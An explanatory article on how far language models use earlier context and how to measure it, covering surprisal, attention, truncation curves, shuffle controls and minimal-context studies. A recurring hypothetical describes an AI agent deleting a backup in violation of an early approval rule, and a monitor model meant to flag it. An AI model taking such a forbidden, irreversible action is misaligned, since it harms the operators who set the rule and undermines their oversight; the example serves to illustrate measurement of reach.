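# How Far Back Language Models Use Their Context, and How to Measure It

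## What it means for a model to reach back

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots run on language models, and so do AI agents, which work through long tasks by issuing commands to a computer and taking in the results. A model's context window is the most text it can accept at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of these windows from a few dozen tokens at most in early models to 4,000, then 128,000, a million and ten million. A million tokens is more than enough for a novel as long as Tolstoy's.

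A model's reach is the distance over which earlier text still matters to its output. The size of the context window is specified, but reach has to be measured, which is harder. A model could take in a 700-page file and still give exactly the answer it would have given from the last page alone. Researchers measure reach in several ways, and their results disagree partly because "matters" can mean different things.

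### Tokens, surprisal and loss

A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, so a token is roughly three quarters of a word. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can handle.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's output therefore becomes part of the context for everything it generates afterwards.

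To score a model on existing text, researchers look up the probability it gave to the actual next token. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. The average surprisal over many tokens is the loss, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a very short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the loss is their average, 2 bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four candidates each time. If adding a sentence in front of the text raises the probability of the third token from 1/8 to 1/2, the surprisals become 1, 2 and 1 bits, the loss falls to 1.33 bits and the perplexity falls to about 2.5. The model has used information in the added sentence to predict the third token.

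### How earlier text gets into a prediction

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. The model then computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position. Text 90,000 tokens back can affect those probabilities only if information from it reaches that vector.

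Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at position *i*, a layer computes a query *qᵢ*. From the vector at each position *j*, it computes a key *kⱼ* and a value *vⱼ*. The score for the pair measures how well query and key match:

score(*i*, *j*) = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer multiplies each value *vⱼ* by its weight and sends the sum to position *i*. When the query at a pronoun matches the key at a name 300 tokens earlier, the layer adds information about the name to the pronoun's vector.

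A causal mask restricts the sum to position *i* and the positions before it. The software sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that position's weight is exactly zero. Training depends on the mask because it lets the model predict every token of a text in one pass without access to the token being predicted. The mask also means that the model computes the vectors for a rule on page 2 with no input from the question on page 250. Those vectors must already contain whatever the question requires, or the model has to work it out at later positions.

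Residual connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it, so information added by one layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This allows information to travel through intermediate positions. For example, attention in layer 10 can move information from position 5,000 to position 50,000, and attention in layer 20 can move it from there to position 95,000. The early text can then affect the output even if the direct attention weight between positions 95,000 and 5,000 is close to zero in every layer, so measuring a model's reach by its direct attention weights alone misses these indirect paths.

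The weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so the model needs a position code. The most common is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference between their angles matters, and that difference depends on the distance *i* − *j*. The pairs rotate at different speeds. Fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slowest pair in the original scheme, with vectors of length 128, takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. To lengthen the context window, developers often slow the rotations so that large distances produce angles that occurred in training.

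*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that models use far less of a long context than its nominal size suggests. It attributes this to too little training at distant positions, position codes that become less effective over long spans, and crowding in the softmax. To illustrate crowding, suppose one relevant token has score *s* and *n* irrelevant tokens all have score 0. The relevant token then receives the weight *eˢ* / (*eˢ* + *n*), so it needs *s* = ln *n* to keep half of the total weight. That is 6.9 for a thousand irrelevant tokens, 11.5 for a hundred thousand and 13.8 for a million, so the required score only doubles as the text grows a thousandfold. Crowding is therefore a reason to expect trouble at long range, but the argument doesn't establish how much. The paper's example windows also hold only 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of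 the current size.

Some designs also remove direct connections between distant tokens to reduce computation, which grows with the square of the text's length when every token is compared with every earlier one. *Primers • Gemma 4* describes this approach in Gemma 4, one of Google's openly downloadable models. Some of its layers attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens, others attend to all earlier tokens, and the final layer always uses full attention. If a model had 30 local layers with windows of 1,000 tokens each, they could relay information across a distance of at most about 30,000 tokens, and anything older would have to come through a full-attention layer.

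### Current window sizes

In late 2026 the leading American laboratories all offer context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The software directory TrustList gives the same figures for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a million tokens for that model and for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis reports a million for Fable 5.2, released in November. Google's *Long context* guide says many Gemini models take a million tokens or more. AI Toolbox, a secondary site, gives an exact figure of 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 models, shared between input and output.

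The window also depends on which product the model is used in. Fable 5 has a context window of a million tokens for developers but 500,000 in the chat application, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The Gemini app's window is 32,000 tokens for people without a paid plan, according to AI Toolbox.

Agents' tasks can outgrow even the largest of these windows. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Millions of tokens do not fit into a window of one million, so some of the earlier text must have dropped out, and only notes or summaries could carry it forward. Anthropic also reported that access to a file-based memory, which can hold such notes, improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model,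 Opus 4.8. This is a company's description of its own product, and it does not show how far back any particular output depended on earlier text.

### Influence, benefit and use

An early passage in a long text can matter to a model's later output in three senses, each with its own test.

- **Influence:** the passage changes the model's output, for better or worse. If removing or altering it shifts the probabilities for the next token, it has influence.
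- **Benefit:** the passage makes the model's prediction of the real next token better. Its size is the surprisal of that token without the passage minus the surprisal with it.
- **Use:** the model completes a task that requires the passage.

Influence concerns all the probabilities the model assigns to the next token, while benefit concerns only the probability of the token that actually came next. Context can easily have a strong influence without being beneficial. Suppose a letter in chapter nine of a novel begins with "Dear" and the next word is "Maria", but chapter two mentions someone called Anna many times. Without chapter two, the model gives "Anna" a probability of 1% and "Maria" 2%. With chapter two in the context, "Anna" rises to 30% and "Maria" falls to 1%. Chapter two strongly influences the output, but it raises the surprisal of "Maria" from 5.6 to 6.6 bits, so the benefit is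 minus one bit. If "Maria" had stayed at 2%, the benefit would have been zero and the influence nearly as large.

A model may also be able to use a distant detail that has almost no benefit for predicting the rest of the text. For example, a 250-page technical manual (about 100,000 tokens at Anthropic's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens) might give a pump's serial number on page 2 and never repeat it. The number would barely help the model predict the other pages. But someone who asks for it after the last page may well get it, because a query about the serial number can match the keys on page 2 whether or not the model used them for any page in between.

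Even if the manual did repeat the number once, the average loss would barely change. Suppose the model averages 2 bits per token, and page 2 reduces the loss on the repeated number from 30 bits to 1. Spread over 100,000 tokens, that 29-bit reduction lowers the perplexity from 4 to 3.9992. A researcher looking only at the average would probably conclude that page 2 had stopped mattering.

APIYI, which resells access to models, reports one request-and-retrieve trial. Its testers planted a fact in a text of 210,657 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra correctly answered a question about it in 10.3 seconds. One success shows that retrieval at this length is possible, but not how often it fails. The text had only 308,000 characters, about one and a half per token, so it cannot have been ordinary English prose. Equal token counts in different tests can therefore represent different amounts of text.

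### A rule 90,000 tokens back

The difference between the three senses matters when someone has to check an agent's work. Suppose a company has an agent move its customer data to new storage, and the record of the job is 100,000 tokens long. The record opens with instructions and background documents, including a rule near token 5,000 that the agent may not delete a backup until an engineer has confirmed in writing that the new copy works. About 90,000 tokens of commands, file listings and error messages follow, which neither repeat the rule nor include a confirmation. Near token 95,000, the disk is full, and the agent deletes a three-month-old backup.

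A second record could be identical to this one except that its rule lets the agent delete any backup more than thirty days old. The same command would then be a violation in the first record and routine in the second, and a reader couldn't distinguish the two from the text near the command.

Developers do write rules like this, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for those whose system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of an agent's context, contains approval rules. The record is also an ordinary length, filling about a tenth of a current context window. The rule has to reach both the agent, just before it issues the command, and a monitor, a model that reads the record of another model's actions and flags misconduct.

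A rule influences the model if swapping it for the other rule, while leaving the rest of the record unchanged, changes the output near token 95,000. The output could be the agent's probability of issuing the delete command or the monitor's probability of raising a flag. The change counts even if it isn't a sensible response to the rule. For example, the strict rule contains the words "delete" and "backup", and it might simply make those words more likely later.

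Benefit measures how much the rule lowers the surprisal of the text that the record actually contains. It can be negative even when the model uses the rule. Suppose a model gives the delete command a probability of 20% without the rule and 2% with the strict rule in its context, because it predicts that agents follow instructions. The agent deleted the backup anyway, so the surprisal of the real text rises from 2.3 to 5.6 bits and the benefit is minus 3.3 bits. Had the agent stopped to ask an engineer, the same rule would probably have produced a positive benefit. This is a problem for anyone hoping to catch violations, because a rule makes violations harder to predict.

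Use is the sense closest to what the company needs. To show use, the monitor must return the right verdict on both records, and the agent must hold back under the strict rule and go ahead under the lenient one. Both cases are necessary because a monitor that flags every deletion gets the first record right without any help from token 5,000. A wrong verdict could mean that the monitor failed to retrieve the rule, or that it retrieved the rule and misapplied it.

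The basic case includes no later copy of the strict rule, because a copy would make the model's reach harder to measure. If the agent had copied the rule into a plan at token 60,000, a model could judge the deletion from text only 35,000 tokens back, and removing the original might not change its judgment.

| Sense of reach | Question about the backup rule | Kind of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Does changing the rule near token 5,000 change the output near token 95,000? | Remove or alter earlier text and compare the model's output probabilities |
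| Benefit | Does the rule make the real text near token 95,000 easier to predict? | Compare the surprisal of the real tokens with and without the earlier text |
| Use | Does the model judge the deletion correctly under both versions of the rule? | Set a task that requires the earlier text and score the answers |

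## Measuring how much predictions improve with more context

Benefit is the easiest of the three senses of reach to measure because it requires only real text and a model's probabilities, with no task to design or answers to grade. A researcher varies how much earlier text the model has and records the surprisal of the tokens that actually follow. The two standard procedures differ in whether they score the same tokens each time the amount of context changes, and they can produce different results on the same documents.

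### Loss by position

The quicker procedure takes one pass per document.

1. Collect many long documents.
2. Run the model over each document from the beginning and record the surprisal of every token.
3. Average the surprisals at each position across the documents.
4. Plot the average against the position.

Because of the causal mask, one forward pass over a document tests the model at every context length up to the full document. A loss curve that is still falling at position 50,000 does not by itself show that the model benefits from text 50,000 tokens back.

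A loss that falls with position in a document doesn't prove that the model is using distant context, because the content at position 50,000 differs from the content at position 500. A novel introduces its people and places in the opening pages, where names are hard to predict. A research paper ends with a list of references, whose rigid format makes some tokens very easy to predict. The loss can therefore fall simply because the text gets easier. It can also rise even when distant context helps, if the text's growing difficulty outweighs that help.

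### Truncation curves

The safer procedure keeps the tokens fixed and changes only what comes before them.

1. Choose a short stretch of text deep inside a document as the target.
2. Give the model only the last few tokens before the target and record the target's average surprisal.
3. Run the model again with twice as many preceding tokens, and keep doubling until the context reaches the start of the document or fills the window.
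4. Repeat with targets from other documents and plot the average loss against the length of the context.

The target's own difficulty stays the same as the context grows, so a drop in its surprisal measures the benefit of the added text. Each context length requires a new run, because deleting early tokens after a full run would not remove the information that attention has already moved from them into the vectors of later tokens.

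*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) writes ℓ(*s*, *t*) for the log-probability of token *t* when the context begins at token *s*. In this notation, loss by position uses only ℓ(1, *t*) as *t* increases, while a truncation curve keeps *t* fixed and moves *s* back towards 1.

Sliding-window evaluation scores nearly every token in a document, whereas testing one stretch per document leaves most of the text unused. For a context length *K*, the model predicts each token from the preceding *K* tokens. Comparing the average loss at *K* and 2*K* on the same tokens shows how much the second *K* tokens of context help. A separate run for every token is slow, so researchers usually move the window by a stride of several tokens and score that many per run. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 256, each scored token has between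 3,840 and 4,095 tokens before it. A longer stride takes less compute but makes the context length less exact.

Truncation still can't isolate the effect of a single passage. In the record where an agent deletes a backup near token 95,000, extending the context from 80,000 tokens to the full record adds the backup rule, but also the background documents and about 10,000 tokens of early commands. Any drop in loss is the combined effect of all three.

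### From 200 tokens to millions

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) truncated the context given to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, with no attention back to individual tokens. The model came within 1% of its best perplexity with the latest 150 tokens on newspaper articles and the latest 250 on Wikipedia articles. The usual summary is that the LSTM benefited from about 200 tokens.

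Individual words differed widely from that average. Determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens, while infrequent words benefited from more than 200. Khandelwal and colleagues also scrambled parts of the context. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing the same stretch with random text from the training data raised it. The LSTM therefore used the distant words but not their order, which suggests that distant text served mainly to indicate the topic.

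Transformers extended the range, though slowly at first. *Beyond the Utterance* (Flynn and Ragni, 2026), a study of speech recognition, reviews the earlier language-model results. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stopped improving at about 1,024 tokens of context in one study, and two designs with restricted attention levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048. Larger models trained on internet-scale data began to level off near 10,000 tokens, and Code Llama, a model for programming code, improved with up to 100,000.

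In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used sliding windows to test three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six books. The loss fell with every doubling of the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. For Yi-6B-200K, it fell from 2.105 to 2.015 nats per token. A nat is the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Hu and colleagues label these values perplexities, but their formula takes no exponential, so they are losses, and the corresponding perplexities are about 8.2 and 7.5.

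The gain from doubling the context window shrank from 0.027 nats at the first doubling to 0.009 at the last. Some of that decline comes from the procedure, because a token at position 10,000 has the same context whether the window holds 32,000 tokens or 64,000. The last doubling left a quarter of Yi's token probabilities unchanged, compared with 4% for the first. Dividing each gain by the share of tokens whose probabilities changed gives 0.028 and 0.012 nats, so the gains still decline, but less steeply.

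A gain of 0.009 nats reduces perplexity by 0.9%. By the 1% standard that Khandelwal and colleagues applied to the LSTM, Yi would count as using no more than 32,000 tokens, even though its loss was still falling. Any single figure for how much context a model benefits from depends on the threshold and on the longest context in the comparison, so the whole loss curve is more informative.

Differences this small can be measured only because the targets stay the same. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which compares truncation curves with a theory of random grammars, puts the noise in the data at long contexts at about 0.02 bits per character. At four characters per token, that is 0.08 bits per token, six times the gain from Yi's last doubling. Much of that noise arises because some passages are harder to predict than others, and that part cancels when the same passages are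 used at both context lengths.

Hu and colleagues also found that when Yi's context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 39.8% of the book's tokens became easier to predict and 35.4% became harder. The distant text therefore affected three quarters of the predictions, but improved only slightly more of them than it worsened. The same average gain can come from a slight gain on every token or a large gain on a few, which is why *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) instead looks for the shortest adequate context for each token.

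The best-known curves for much longer inputs come from Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5. The model's loss kept falling up to a million tokens on long documents and ten million on code, while the previous model's loss stopped improving at 32,000. The curves plot loss against position, so changes in content over the course of a document also affect them. Each point is a cumulative average, the mean loss over all tokens up to that position, so a curve can keep falling after additional context has stopped helping.

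In November 2026 the start-up Mirendil (2026) announced that its coding model, Fern, holds up to 10 million tokens of context, which the company describes as enough for days of an agent's work. The announcement doesn't include a loss curve, so it isn't evidence that predictions keep improving up to that length. A high retrieval score wouldn't show this either, because retrieval tests measure whether a model can use its context, not how much that context improves its predictions.

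### How a falling curve can mislead

A change in the mix of documents can make the average loss fall at later positions even when more context doesn't improve predictions. Suppose half the documents in a collection are news stories 5,000 tokens long, with a constant loss of 3 bits per token, and half are manuals 50,000 tokens long, with a constant loss of 2 bits. The average loss is 2.5 bits up to token 5,000 and 2 bits after it, because only the manuals are left. This error appears as a step in the curve at the length where many documents end. Averaging only over documents long enough to cover the whole range removes it.

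A second failure comes from cutting long texts into chunks and scoring each chunk separately. The first tokens of every chunk have little context, so their loss is high, and they make up a smaller share of longer chunks. Suppose a model benefits from only the previous 200 tokens, and its loss is one bit higher on average for tokens with less context than that. Those early tokens add 0.2 bits to the average loss with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 0.02 bits with 10,000 and 0.002 bits with 100,000. The average loss keeps falling as chunks get longer, even though the model gains nothing from context more than 200 tokens back. Gemini 1.5's cumulative averages have the same defect, because high loss at the start of a text counts for less as the average includes more tokens.

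Flynn and Ragni call this problem context fragmentation and note that many earlier speech studies overlooked it. Researchers can check for it by scoring only tokens that have the full context length before them. If the gain vanishes, it came from the tokens near the start of each chunk, which have little context. After correcting for this, Flynn and Ragni found that their speech models still benefited from up to 21.8 minutes of audio, but the result depended heavily on the test recordings. On recordings similar to the training data, context beyond 20 to 82 seconds brought no meaningful benefit.

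Truncation also has a start problem, though a milder one, because it gives the model a text that begins mid-sentence. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that different models' losses differed surprisingly widely at the shortest contexts but agreed well at long ones. The short-context end of a truncation curve therefore depends more on the choice of model than the rest does.

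Repeated text is another source of long-range gains. Hu and colleagues counted how often each five-token phrase occurred in the newly added context, relative to the context the model already had. The more the added text repeated a phrase, the more the prediction of its last token tended to improve, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. This improvement is real, but copying alone can produce it. An agent's record may repeat the same file paths and error messages for 90,000 tokens, and the model's loss on it could fall steadily with longer context even if the backup rule contributes nothing. A researcher can check for this by excluding tokens that complete a repeated phrase from the loss and seeing whether the curve still falls.

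Hu and colleagues also found that their models' probabilities became more concentrated as the context grew, including on wrong tokens, and suggested that this overconfidence might help explain the falling loss. But extra confidence lowers the loss only if the predictions are accurate enough to justify it, and otherwise raises it. Suppose a model gives one of two candidates a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its average surprisal is 0.97 bits. If it raises the probability to 90% but is still right only 60% of the time, the average rises to 1.42 bits.

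Measurements mostly confirm this. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) kept a block of 32 tokens fixed and extended the text before it from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, roughly 25,000 tokens of English. It compared the models' actual surprisal with the surprisal expected if their probabilities were accurate. The expected surprisal fell by 1.3 to 1.5 bits per token, and the actual surprisal stayed between zero and four percent above it at every context length. *Large language models and the entropy of English* found that the two agreed closely at long contexts for three of four models. The fourth, Qwen3, was overconfident, but its loss was about the same as the others'.

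### Real context against scrambled context

The earlier text could be helping through the content of particular sentences, its general vocabulary, or a hint about what sort of text this is, and none of these checks distinguishes between them. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, separated these possibilities with a control in which the model gets the same words in random order.

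Barenholtz took 449 documents from ten collections of novels, news, prepared talks and spontaneous speech, in seven languages from six families, and selected a 30-token target from the middle of each document. Barenholtz used Llama-3.1-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, to score each target with no context and then with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 preceding tokens. At each length, Barenholtz also shuffled all the preceding tokens and scored the same target again.

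The gain per token from real context is the drop in the target's perplexity when the context grows from 256 to 512 tokens, divided by the 256 added tokens. The same calculation with shuffled context gives the gain from the words without their order. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves *P*(*d*), the benefit per token that depends on word order at a distance of *d* tokens. Here *d* is 362, the geometric mean of 256 and 512.

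In all ten collections, *P*(*d*) was positive at every distance from about 11 tokens to about 724, the midpoint of the last step. It followed a power law, falling in proportion to *d*⁻ᵃ for some exponent *a*. The exponent averaged 1.04, so *P*(*d*) was roughly proportional to 1/*d*, and text ten times as far back gave about a tenth of the benefit per token. An exponential decline, which would imply a typical distance at which the benefit fades, fitted worse in every collection.

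The control mattered because raw perplexity gave a false positive on random text. Barenholtz also made sequences of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that earlier tokens could not help predict the next one. Raw perplexity still fell with longer context, along an apparent power law with a slope of −1.27 for Llama and −1.34 for a second model, Mistral-7B. A likely reason is that a model trained on real text starts by giving high probabilities to ordinary continuations, and each random token moves it towards spreading probability more evenly. *P*(*d*) was close to zero at all distances on these sequences, because shuffling random text leaves it just as random.

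This is a problem for any long-range curve without a shuffle control, including those of Hu and colleagues and Gemini 1.5. A smooth power-law decline in raw perplexity doesn't show that a model is using the order of distant text. The curve can still correctly measure how much the distant text helps. If the vocabulary of chapter two makes chapter nine easier to predict, chapter two has helped, but the shuffle control removes most of that benefit because it is meant to isolate the effect of order.

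Barenholtz then tested what kind of order mattered at long range. Shuffling whole sentences, while keeping the word order within each one, hurt predictions mainly within the last 100 tokens. Beyond that, most of the remaining benefit came from intact sentences, regardless of their order. This refines what Khandelwal and colleagues found with the LSTM. Distant word order did affect the newer models' predictions, but largely because it made the sentences meaningful.

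The full shuffle scrambles all of the preceding text, so with 1,024 tokens of context even the words just before the target are out of place. A second experiment avoided this by shuffling one distant band of tokens and leaving everything nearer intact. The benefit of order inside the band was positive at every distance, but it fell faster than 1/*d*, with an exponent of about 1.3, and faster still at the longest distances. Barenholtz concludes that the 1/*d* law belongs to the ordered context as a whole and is not the sum of separate contributions from each distant passage. That may be right, in which case the law can't be used to estimate how much one particular passage contributes.

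Removing one sentence at a time is a more direct test. In English novels and talks, deleting a sentence within the last 32 tokens made the target harder to predict about 90% of the time. Deleting one more than 500 tokens back did so 55 to 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

It is less clear how much of the result comes from language and how much from the models. The same procedure gave no clean power law for DNA and proteins, using models built for them, so the method doesn't produce one automatically. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern as Llama on the collections used to test both. But both are transformers of similar size, and they could share a tendency to give distant text less weight. Barenholtz lists testing models without the transformer architecture as a remaining check. Both models may also have been trained on the older novels, in which case longer context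 could help them recognise a book they had partly memorised. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result, since unrehearsed conversations gave a similar exponent.

The individual exponents are also uncertain. Each fit used only seven points, and the results ranged from 0.75 for Turkish talks (12 documents) to 1.31 for French talks (31 documents). Barenholtz rechecked nine collections, averaging over 20 shuffles instead of one. This narrowed the range in those collections to 0.87 to 1.19 and left the mean at 1.04.

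### Why the unit matters

Barenholtz's main interpretation is that each tenfold band of distance contributes about equally. Text between 100 and 1,000 tokens back has much less benefit per token than text between 10 and 100 tokens back, but there is ten times as much of it. Whether the two effects cancel depends on the exponent. If the benefit per token is proportional to *d*⁻ᵃ, each band contributes

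10 × 10⁻ᵃ = 10¹⁻ᵃ

times as much as the band before it. At an exponent of exactly 1 the ratio is 1. At 1.04 it is 0.91, so the next band contributes 9% less, which supports the claim of rough equality.

The average exponent of 1.04 comes from differences in perplexity. When Barenholtz repeated the analysis with log-probabilities, the average exponent rose to 1.18 and the ratio fell to 0.66, which means each band contributes about a third less than the one before.

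The two units give different results because perplexity gives more weight to difficult text. A drop from 200 to 190 and a drop from 20 to 19 are both reductions of 5%, or 0.074 bits of surprisal per token. The first counts ten times as much as the second in perplexity, but they count equally in log-probability. Log-probability gains from successive bands also add up to the total reduction in loss. Benefit defined as a difference in surprisals is already in log-probability units, so 1.18 is the better figure for how benefit divides between near and distant text.

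Within the measured range the choice makes a moderate difference. Over a modern context window it would make a large one, if the power law continued that far:

| Distance back, in tokens | Contribution at *a* = 1.04 | Contribution at *a* = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (extrapolated) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 (extrapolated) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
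| 100,000 to 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Text more than 1,000 tokens back would account for 54% of the benefit in this table if measured in perplexity, but 36% if measured in log-probability. A developer could use the same experiment to argue that most of the benefit of a million-token window comes from distant text, or that most of it comes from the last page or two.

The extrapolation is open to doubt in either unit. An exponent of 1 or less can't hold indefinitely, because the gains from successive bands would add up without limit, and the total reduction in loss can't exceed the loss the model started with. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that an ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty falls as a power law in context length. If the gap between that uncertainty and its floor shrinks in proportion to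 *n*⁻ᵍ, where *n* is the context length and *g* is positive, the benefit per token falls in proportion to *n*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵍ⁾. The exponent for benefit is then above 1, and 1.18 would correspond to a *g* of 0.18.

The books that Hu and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison at longer range. Distances grew sixteenfold between the first doubling of the context and the last. With an exponent of 1.04, the last doubling should bring 90% of the gain of the first, and with 1.18 it should bring 61%. After correction for the tokens whose predictions didn't change, it brought between 32% and 43% in the three models. The loss therefore fell more slowly at long range than either version of the law predicts. This is weak evidence about language, because the experiment used six books and had no shuffle control. The models also dated from 2024 and had artificially extended windows, so they may have benefited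 less from distant context than newer models would.

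## Finding the shortest context that gives the same prediction

To find out which predictions depend on distant text, researchers hide the text before each prediction and restore it gradually, starting with the most recent tokens. The sufficient context length is the length of the shortest stretch of recent text that gives the same prediction as the full context. This length depends heavily on what counts as the same prediction.

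### Minimal context length

Vakilian and colleagues, in *Short-Context Dominance*, proposed two definitions. The simpler one, minimal context length (MCL), requires the model to predict the real next token with some confidence:

MCL = the smallest *ℓ* for which the last *ℓ* tokens make the real next token the model's top choice, with *p*₁ − *p*₂ ≥ 0.2

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the top choice and *p*₂ that of the runner-up.

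The experiments used three openly downloadable models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Contexts were up to 1,000 tokens long in three datasets (news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories written in response to prompts) and 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long in three others (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters). Each dataset contributed 10,000 predictions from 100 documents. The sample included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context.

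For each prediction, the search began with the last 32 tokens and added 16 at a time in short documents or 64 in long ones until the model met both conditions. The researchers masked the earlier tokens from attention instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

Between 75% and 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, or about 70 English words. In long documents, the search tried 32 tokens, then 96, then 160. The number of predictions that needed a given length fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 2 and 2.5 in short documents and between 1.5 and 2 in long ones, so more predictions in long documents needed distant context. The same steep decline appeared in eight languages, in programming code, and in mathematical and medical text. It was slightly steeper in reasoning written by another language model.

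### Testing the 75–80% figure

Vakilian and colleagues kept only correct, confident predictions so that the models' mistakes would not distort the results. But nearby words often determine easy tokens, such as "of" after "in front". The filter removes harder tokens, such as a name when several characters could be meant, and distant text may matter more for those. If the filter kept half of all tokens, and 78% of those needed at most 96 tokens of context, the share among all tokens could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how many of the removed tokens also needed at most 96.

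MCL also doesn't measure any improvement from context added after the model first succeeds. Suppose the last 32 tokens give the real next word a probability of 35% and its closest rival 15%, and the full context raises the real word to 95%. The MCL is 32, even though the earlier text lowers the real word's surprisal from 1.5 bits to 0.07. Vakilian and colleagues repeated the test with margins of 0.05 and 0.1 and again found a steep decline. But both margins are looser than 0.2, so these results don't show how much context the model needs to become nearly certain.

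### Comparing whole distributions

The second definition, distributionally aware MCL (DaMCL), compares the model's probabilities for all candidate tokens:

DaMCL = the smallest *ℓ* for which JSD(*p*ₗ, *p*) ≤ *ε*

Here *p* is the distribution given the full context, *p*ₗ is the distribution given the last *ℓ* tokens, and *ε* is the similarity threshold. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With *m* as the average of two distributions *p* and *q*,

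JSD(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*))

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. If a short context gives two candidates probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the full context gives them 80% and 20%, the distance is about 0.16. This is within a threshold of 0.2 but not within 0.1. Vakilian and colleagues tested both thresholds.

At 0.2, short contexts were still the most common result, but by a smaller margin than with MCL. At 0.1, the distribution was flatter and sometimes U-shaped, with many predictions needing either very little of the text or nearly all of it. The U-shape came mainly from short texts, especially those of up to 200 tokens. Predictions in long documents rarely needed the whole context.

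"Very little" can also be misleading here, because this experiment measured context as a percentage of the text, starting with the last 10%. In a document of 6,500 tokens, that is already 650 tokens. A comparison at fixed lengths, using LLaMA-3, is easier to interpret:

| Text | Recent tokens available | Predictions they suffice for, by MCL | Predictions they suffice for, by DaMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
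| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia articles | 64 | 78% | 32% |

The paper doesn't state which similarity threshold it used for this comparison. By the distribution-based definition, a short context was enough for only a minority of predictions. "Short-context dominance" therefore fairly describes how often a model can guess the next word from nearby text, but not how often its probabilities stay about the same without the earlier text.

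DaMCL doesn't need the real next token, so it can be used on predictions that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. It also detects the rise from 35% to 95% that MCL misses. However, it doesn't measure whether context improves the prediction, because a shift towards a wrong token counts as much as a shift towards the right one.

It can also miss changes in unlikely tokens. Before comparing distributions, Vakilian and colleagues often applied nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold at least 90% of the probability. Suppose a rule early in an agent's record lowers the probability of a delete command from 8% to 0.1%, and one other token has all the remaining probability. Nucleus sampling removes the delete command in both cases, so the measured distance is zero.

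Under either definition, a sufficient context could be short because the text depends only on recent tokens or because the model fails to use earlier ones. A model that used only the last 100 tokens would have a short sufficient context for every prediction, even if the text depended on earlier chapters. The longest contexts in these experiments were also only 7,000 tokens, less than 1% of a current million-token window.

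### Which tokens need distant text

Hu and colleagues, who tested models on six books with up to 64,000 tokens of context, also compared the gains across types of word. Each doubling of the context generally improved predictions most for nouns and adjectives and least for grammatical words and punctuation. In most word classes, predictions improved more for the first token of a word than for later ones, which the model can often predict from the beginning of the word. Context length also had more effect on predictions of tokens that were rare in the training data, provided that the added text didn't change how often the relevant phrase was repeated.

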